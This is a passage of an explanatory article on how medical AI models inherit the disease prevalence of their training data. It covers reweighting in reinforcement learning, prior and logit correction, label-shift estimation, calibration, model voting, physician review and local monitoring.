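Reinforcement learning has its own imbalance. In GRPO, a common method, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each question counts about equally, so the most common types of question dominate training.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QoQ-Med*, modified this method for a model that covers nine clinical domains, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and heart recordings. Their version, DRPO, divides the training signal for each question by

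√(number of questions from that domain in the batch) × average reward in that domain

Suppose a batch has 400 chest X-ray questions with an average reward of 0.8 and 25 mammography questions with an average reward of 0.4. The divisors are 16 and 2, so each mammography question counts eight times as much as each X-ray question. Together, the mammography questions have half the influence of the X-ray questions, up from one sixteenth. DRPO then groups the questions within each domain by the pattern of rewards they earned, and repeats the step across those groups.

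Averaged over eight image types, F1 rose from 0.200 with GRPO to 0.286 with DRPO, an increase of 43%. DRPO's F1 was also 22% higher than that of PPO, an older method that needs more computation. Balancing the domains alone raised F1 to 0.259, which was most of the gain over GRPO. DRPO adds little computation, since all the reward calculations together take less than 2% of the training time.

The gains were uneven. F1 rose from 0.396 to 0.652 for MRI but fell from 0.404 to 0.303 for pathology slides. For chest X-rays it rose only from 0.096 to 0.125, and accuracy fell from 69.6% to 69.1%.

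DRPO balances types of image, but a model could still learn a skewed mix of normal and abnormal cases within each type. The second step might help indirectly. If a model keeps answering "no finding", questions about diseased patients will earn low rewards, and the second step will give them more weight in training. But it will also give more weight to questions that earn low rewards because the image is ambiguous or the label is wrong. Dai and colleagues do not give separate error rates for healthy and diseased patients. In one of their examples, the trained model identified a pacemaker on a chest X-ray but still answered "no finding", although the correct label was "support devices".

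### Training a model to express doubt

A model could also be trained to indicate when the evidence does not settle a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues trained a set of models, *ConfiDx*, to do this using hospital notes. They collected the official diagnostic criteria for each disease, marked the evidence for them in the notes, and masked some of that evidence in half of the notes. The models learned to give a diagnosis, explain it, and indicate whether the evidence was sufficient and what was missing.

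In one case, the fine-tuned Llama model diagnosed acute liver failure. The criteria require ruling out earlier cirrhosis, and the model's answer included a note that nothing in the record did so. The original Llama model diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis, and its answer described the evidence as sufficient.

Before fine-tuning, the best of the four models recognised only 5.7% of the notes with missing evidence. Afterwards, the four recognised between 59% and 66%. The average was 50% on notes from another hospital system and 47% on diseases absent from the training data, so the skill generalised fairly well. Recognising missing evidence also depended less on the variety of patients than diagnosis did. A model trained on a tenth of the notes recognised 15% of the cases with missing evidence, but 53% when Zhou and colleagues duplicated that tenth to fill the training set.

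Splitting the notes evenly between complete and masked also creates an artificial prevalence, in this case of missing information. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of American primary care in which 13.6% of consultations lacked some clinical information. Their best published scores, if they belong to the same model, imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the complete notes. At the survey's rate, 136 of every 1,000 consultations would have missing information. The model would correctly flag about 89 of these and wrongly flag about 170 of the others. Only about a third of its warnings would be right, compared with about 77% on the test set, so doctors might soon start to ignore them.

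It is also uncertain whether this training reduces overcalling. Every patient in the study had one of the listed diseases, and the correct answer for a masked note still named the disease. The models therefore learned to attach a warning to a diagnosis, and never saw a healthy patient. Also training on healthy patients and on ambiguous cases that later proved harmless would make the method more relevant to diagnostic bias.

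### Publishing the case mix

Developers who cannot remove a skew can at least disclose it. Maslenkova and colleagues argue for openness about training data in general, and they published a detailed account of their own medical corpus. For each of 15 sources, they list the number of documents, the share of duplicates removed and the number of tokens. For example, 43.6% of the text came through one index of academic papers, and 9,377 documents were clinical guidelines. But the account does not give the share of patients who were healthy or had a particular disease, which a clinic would need to know to anticipate a diagnostic bias.

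Their experiments also suggest that disclosing what is in the training data cannot replace testing the finished model. They trained three small model designs on each of three text collections, using 89 billion tokens per model, and compared how readily the models prescribed opioids to different groups. The results varied with the design as well as the text. Among the models trained on one web collection, for example, the Llama design prescribed more opioids when the prompt named almost any ethnic group, while the other two often prescribed fewer. This evidence is limited to demographic biases in models with at most 179 million parameters.

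*GreenRFM* (2026), which describes a model for reading radiology scans, reports how many of the 29,377 examples in one of its chest datasets are positive, negative, and uncertain or missing for each abnormality. This is closer to what a clinic would need. Lung nodules are present in 75.5% of the examples, so a model that learned this frequency would predict a nodule in about three out of four patients.

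An enlarged heart is labelled as present in 2.7% of the examples and as absent in 19.6%, while the other 77.7% have no clear label. The prevalence is 2.7% if every unlabelled heart is normal, but 12.2% if those examples are left out, which makes the odds of an enlarged heart five times higher. Which figure a model learns depends on how its developers treated the missing labels. A useful disclosure would state how they did so, whether the counts refer to patients, reports or sentences, and what the mix was after any discarding, repetition or weighting.

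## Can the bias be corrected after training?

A clinic that adopts a finished model cannot change the training reports, but it can adjust the model's answers. If the only fault is a wrong prior, the adjustment is simple arithmetic. The clinic will find it harder to obtain the two inputs, which are the condition's prevalence among its patients and a trustworthy probability from the model.

### Prior correction

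Prior correction takes the archive's odds of disease out of each estimate and puts the clinic's in:

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − ln(training odds) + ln(clinic's odds)

With a prevalence of 80% in training and 10% at the clinic, the odds are 4 and 1/9, and their logarithms are 1.386 and −2.197. The correction therefore subtracts 3.58 from every patient's log-odds, which divides the odds by 36, as in the earlier example. An estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0, so it drops to −3.58, or 2.7%. An estimate of 90% drops to 20%.

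*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same rule for any number of diagnoses. The rule multiplies each probability by the ratio of the clinic's prevalence to the training prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the training archive is 20% normal, 50% pneumonia and 30% effusion, while the clinic's patients are 90%, 6% and 4%. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the corrected probabilities are about 94%, 4% and 2%.

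The rule is right only if each diagnosis looks the same in the archive and at the clinic. If a diagnosis looks different in the two places, the correction can turn overcalling into undercalling, as in the earlier example of the faint shadow.

The model's probabilities must also be correct for patients like those in the archive. In the earlier example, overconfidence squared the odds for a patient with uninformative findings from 4 to 16. Dividing 16 by 36 gives a probability of 31%. Halving the log-odds before dividing undoes the squaring and gives the correct probability, 10%.

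Finally, the training odds in the formula have to be the odds the model learned. Label counts from the archive are only a guide to these, because the base model's existing biases or a round of reinforcement learning may have shifted the learned odds away from the archive's.

#### Choosing a threshold

Even if the probability is correct, a threshold is still needed to decide when to name the disease. The table shows how the specialised model from the invented hospital performs at different thresholds for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, calculated with the same signal detection theory as before.

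| Rule | Sick patients found, of 100 | False diagnoses, of 900 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as delivered | 90 | 225 | 29% |
| Corrected, names disease above 10% | 84 | 148 | 36% |
| Corrected, names disease above 50% | 44 | 16 | 73% |

The last rule gives the fewest total errors, but it misses more than half of the sick patients. The middle rule is right if a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Correcting the prior gives the model no new information about any patient, so each reduction in false alarms comes with more missed cases.

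### Estimating the clinic's prevalence without labels

A clinic may not know how many of its patients have a condition, but researchers have two main ways to estimate the number from the model's answers alone.

The older one uses the model's known error rates. The share of patients called diseased is made up of correct calls and false alarms, so

prevalence = (share called diseased − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

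At the clinic in the table, the model as delivered classifies 31.5% of patients as diseased. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false alarm rate is 25%, so the estimated prevalence is (0.315 − 0.25)/(0.90 − 0.25), or 10%, which is correct.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended this method to many classes and proved that its estimates converge on the correct values as the data grow. The method works even if the model is biased or poorly calibrated, because it uses only the model's answers and error rates. In the paper's example, a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease, flags 5% of patients in January. The true rate is probably higher, since a model trained on August's low rate will underestimate pneumonia whenever it is unsure.

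The estimated prevalence can be very imprecise. If the hospital measured the error rates on 200 healthy and 200 diseased cases, and the clinic has 1,000 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so testing the model on more healthy patients would narrow the interval more than collecting more unlabelled ones. The method also becomes unreliable when a model barely separates the groups. GPT-4o's sensitivity and false alarm rate on the brain scans from Cologne were only 8 percentage points apart, so a change of one point in the share of positive calls would move the estimated prevalence by 12.5 points.

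Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, that uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. It takes the training prevalence as its first estimate of the clinic's prevalence, then replaces that estimate with the average of the model's probabilities over the clinic's patients. It corrects each patient's probability using the new estimate, averages again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing much.

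Suppose 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones have a certain sign on their X-rays. A model trained on data where 80% of patients are sick predicts a 94% chance of disease for patients with the sign and 50% for those without it. At a clinic where 10% of patients are sick, 26% have the sign, so the model's average prediction is 61%. Using that average as the new estimate of prevalence, adjusting the predictions to match, and averaging them again gives 44%. Further rounds give 32%, 25% and 20%, and the estimate eventually settles at the correct 10%.

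Saerens and colleagues tested the method on three small medical data sets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases of each class, then tested them on sets in which the smaller class made up 20%.

| Data set | Estimated share of the smaller class | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected with the estimate | Accuracy, corrected with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
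| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The correction helped every time, and the estimated share worked nearly as well as the true one. But for diabetes and liver disorders, the corrected networks were still less accurate than a program that always named the larger class, which would be right in 80% of cases. The networks had trained on so few cases that their probabilities were probably too rough for the correction to work fully.

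On artificial data, correction slightly lowered a model's accuracy when the prevalence had not changed. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first running a statistical test that compares how well the old and new prevalences explain the unlabelled data. Newer methods continue to appear. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for instance, adjusts the estimate one case at a time and reports better results than EM on two standard sets of small images.

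#### A test on language models

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tests the EM correction on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option a user supplies. The paper uses non-medical tasks and resamples the test sets to change how common each class is while keeping the texts within each class the same, which isolates the effect of prevalence.

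The researchers had no training frequencies for Jev, so they used its average prediction on a set of unlabelled examples as an "implicit prior". A clinic could do the same with a specialised model whose developers have not published the case mix, if it has cases similar to those in the training archive. If the model is well calibrated, its average predicted probability for a diagnosis equals the prevalence of that diagnosis among those cases. However, on two of the five data sets, the implicit priors of the untuned models were far from the true class frequencies.

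The correction reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two tasks where its calibration was worst. The effect on the other three tasks was not statistically significant. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the error much more, so it is the better option for a clinic that can obtain labels.

### Logit adjustment for many diagnoses

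Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, applied the first half of prior correction to image classifiers with many classes, some very rare. Before choosing the highest-scoring class, they subtract a multiple of the logarithm of its training frequency:

adjusted score = score − τ × ln(training frequency)

With τ set to 1, the model predicts as if every class were equally common. Other values of τ compensate for overconfidence or underconfidence. The training loss can include the same adjustment.

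In MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusions are about 14 times as common as fractures. If a model had to choose between the two, the adjustment would multiply the odds of fracture by about 14. This minimises the average of the error rates for each class, which is sensible if rare classes matter as much as common ones. A clinic where effusions really are more common should then add the logarithms of its own class frequencies to complete the prior correction.

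Menon and colleagues also point out a weakness of weighting the loss during training. A model that fits its training data perfectly has a loss of zero whatever the weights, so weighting may barely change the model. Adjusting the model's scores after training avoids this problem.

Models can still get rare diagnoses wrong. According to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), a model sees too few examples of a rare class to learn its full range of appearances, so the class effectively looks different in training and in use. Changing the prior cannot correct this difference.

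### Fine-tuning followed by calibration

All these methods need good probabilities, and language models often don't provide them. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five tasks, including sorting news articles and bank customers' questions. To get a probability for each class, they multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in its name, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

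Before fine-tuning, the Llama model's choices were better than chance, but its probabilities were extremely poor. On four of the five tasks, their cross-entropy was worse than that of predictions based only on class frequencies, without the text. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters greatly improved the choices and also the probabilities, but left the model overconfident.

Estienne and colleagues therefore combined fine-tuning with calibration in three stages:

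1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples.
2. Use the other 30% to fit a calibrator, a simple formula that rescales the model's log-probabilities.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on all the examples, and apply the calibrator from the second stage to its output.

The calibrator must be fitted to examples that the model has not trained on. The model already seems well calibrated on its training examples, so a calibrator fitted to them would change nothing. The combined method matched or beat the alternatives on every task, for both choices and probabilities.

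Results from Estienne and colleagues also suggest that models learn the case mix of their training examples. A calibrator can multiply the log-probabilities by a constant, which corrects overconfidence, or add a constant for each class, which corrects a wrong prior. Adding constants helped a great deal before fine-tuning, but multiplication alone worked best afterwards. The team concludes that fine-tuning had already corrected the prior, as would be expected if a model learns the class frequencies of its training examples. This evidence is indirect because the team did not vary those frequencies.

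They also tested each model on examples from the same source as its training data, with the same prompt. A clinic using a model trained on a hospital archive would be applying it to cases from a different source. Rescaling fitted to the archive would correct overconfidence but leave the archive's prior in place. The clinic would still need to correct that prior, ideally with its own labelled cases.

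#### Balancing the accuracy of each class

Earlier work on language models often aimed to treat all classes equally. In *Balancing Class Accuracies for Language Models in Inference Time*, Lin and You (2024) had Llama-2-13B sort 5,000 news articles by topic. The model recognised only 19% of the technology articles and labelled most of the rest as business. Lin and You then multiplied each topic's probability by a weight, chosen on labelled examples to reduce both errors and differences in accuracy between classes. Accuracy on technology rose to 84%, while accuracy on business fell from 97% to 85%.

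Across seven tasks, the average gap in accuracy between pairs of classes shrank from 40.5 to 14.3 percentage points, and average overall accuracy rose from 59.4% to 69.2%. The model had not been fine-tuned on these tasks, so its bias came from earlier training or from the prompt. Equal accuracy is also a questionable target for diagnosis, because a model that met it would have the same sensitivity and specificity at every clinic, regardless of how common the disease was or how harmful a missed case would be.

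### Why free-text reports resist correction

A written report has no single number to subtract 3.58 from, because the probability of pneumonia is spread over many wordings. Making the word "pneumonia" less likely would not help, because it would also suppress sentences such as "no evidence of pneumonia". A report also covers many findings, each with its own prevalence.

A clinic can instead ask the model a yes/no question about each finding, read the probabilities of the two answers, and correct them. It could then check a draft report by flagging any finding whose corrected probability is below the threshold. If the model's provider does not release token probabilities, the clinic can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

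A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. In *HalluCXR*, Qwen2-VL gave 100% as its confidence for 89% of its answers, and about three quarters of those answers contained an error.

Questions can also appear to work better than they do. In the same study, the share of answers with an error was 18 to 75 percentage points lower for yes/no questions than for open descriptions, but the comparison is uneven because an open description can be wrong about a dozen findings and a yes/no answer about only one. The correct answer was also "yes" 79% of the time, so a program that always said "yes" would have an error rate of 21%. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates, at about 21%, but their balanced accuracy was 53% and 50%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

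The best safeguard is to set the threshold for each finding using local cases with a reliable diagnosis. The clinic ranks these cases by the model's log-odds and picks a cutoff that gives an acceptable balance of missed cases and false alarms. This works even if nobody knows the training prevalence, and it accounts for any difference in how the disease looks locally. However, it requires enough local cases of each finding, which is a serious obstacle for rare findings.

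### Combining several models

Another option is to have several models vote. *HalluCXR* tried this with its six models on 12 possible findings per X-ray. The last column of the table gives discrimination (d′), calculated from the published rates.

| Rule for reporting a finding | False findings, when absent | Missed findings, when present | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model names it | 32.9% | 12.4% | 1.60 |
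| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% | 1.57 |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% | 1.81 |
| Votes weighted by each model's calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% | 1.65 |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% | 1.60 |

The last rule cut false findings by 84.8%, but it raised the share of real findings missed from about one in eight to more than half. The 84.8% is also relative to the first rule, which collects the false findings of all six models and is unlikely to be used by a hospital. A comparison with the best single model would be more useful.

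Discrimination hardly changed between most of the voting rules, which mainly moved the threshold. A clinic could do that with less computation by using one model and a corrected prior. Requiring four votes did raise d′, but it missed nearly three quarters of the real findings. Voting is also unlikely to remove a bias that all the models share, and six models fine-tuned on the same archive could all learn the same case mix.

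### Does review by doctors catch the errors?

*HalluCXR* presents voting as a filter before human review, and developers often rely on a doctor to catch a model's mistakes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested how doctors respond to good and bad suggestions. They recruited 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, seven at each of four levels of experience, from doctors just past residency to consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five patients with different rare blood diseases, in three steps:

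1. The physician read the admission record and gave a diagnosis without help.
2. The physician saw ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 and answered again.
3. The physician saw the model's reasoning and gave a final answer.

The physicians scored significantly higher after seeing the list, but seeing the reasoning did not improve their scores significantly further. The less experienced doctors benefited most, and the haematologists did not improve significantly.

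The benefit largely disappeared when physicians saw what Yu and colleagues call a biased response, a list without the correct diagnosis. The odds that a physician's second answer was no better than the first were 45.9 times as high as when the list contained the correct diagnosis. After the physicians saw the reasoning, the odds ratio was 54.2, so the reasoning did not help them recover. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 to 5,868 and about 7 to 6,921.

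Part of this effect is almost inevitable, because a list that omits the right diagnosis cannot help a doctor find it. The odds ratios combine answers that stayed the same with answers that became worse, so they do not separate doctors who were misled from those who were not helped. Physicians rated the biased responses as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so their ratings do not show that they noticed the problem in time.

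The study also applies only indirectly to the bias discussed here. Its models had no medical fine-tuning, and it counted any response that missed the diagnosis as biased, whatever the reason. Every patient was ill, so the study does not show whether a doctor would reject a false diagnosis of pneumonia in a healthy person. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that human review will remove a model's errors, particularly when the reviewer is not a specialist.

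### Local validation and monitoring

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends revisiting a medical model's calibration, decision threshold and performance measures when the model moves to a place with a different disease prevalence. Accuracy and F1, two of the most common measures, depend on prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) gives similar advice and notes that prevalence can vary with the season.

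A clinic should therefore test the model on its own patients before relying on it, with the prompt and software version it will use in practice. The sample has to include patients the model called healthy, because checking only the positive calls gives the positive predictive value but does not show how often the model misses disease. Doctors should establish the correct diagnoses without seeing the model's answers, which could influence them.

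After that, tracking the share of positive calls is an easy way to notice a change in prevalence. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if each disease keeps the same appearance, this share changes only when the prevalence does. Methods such as the one in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) are designed to track disease proportions as cases arrive. In the invented clinic, a winter outbreak that raised the prevalence of pneumonia from 10% to 20% would raise the share of positive calls from 31.5% to 38%, a clear change in a month with 1,000 patients.

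But a new X-ray machine could produce the same 38% by raising the false alarm rate from 25% to 32%, with no more pneumonia than before. A system that automatically treated the rise as an outbreak would increase its prior and overcall pneumonia even more. The clinic can distinguish an outbreak from a higher false alarm rate only by using a fresh sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses, so it should collect one before changing the correction.
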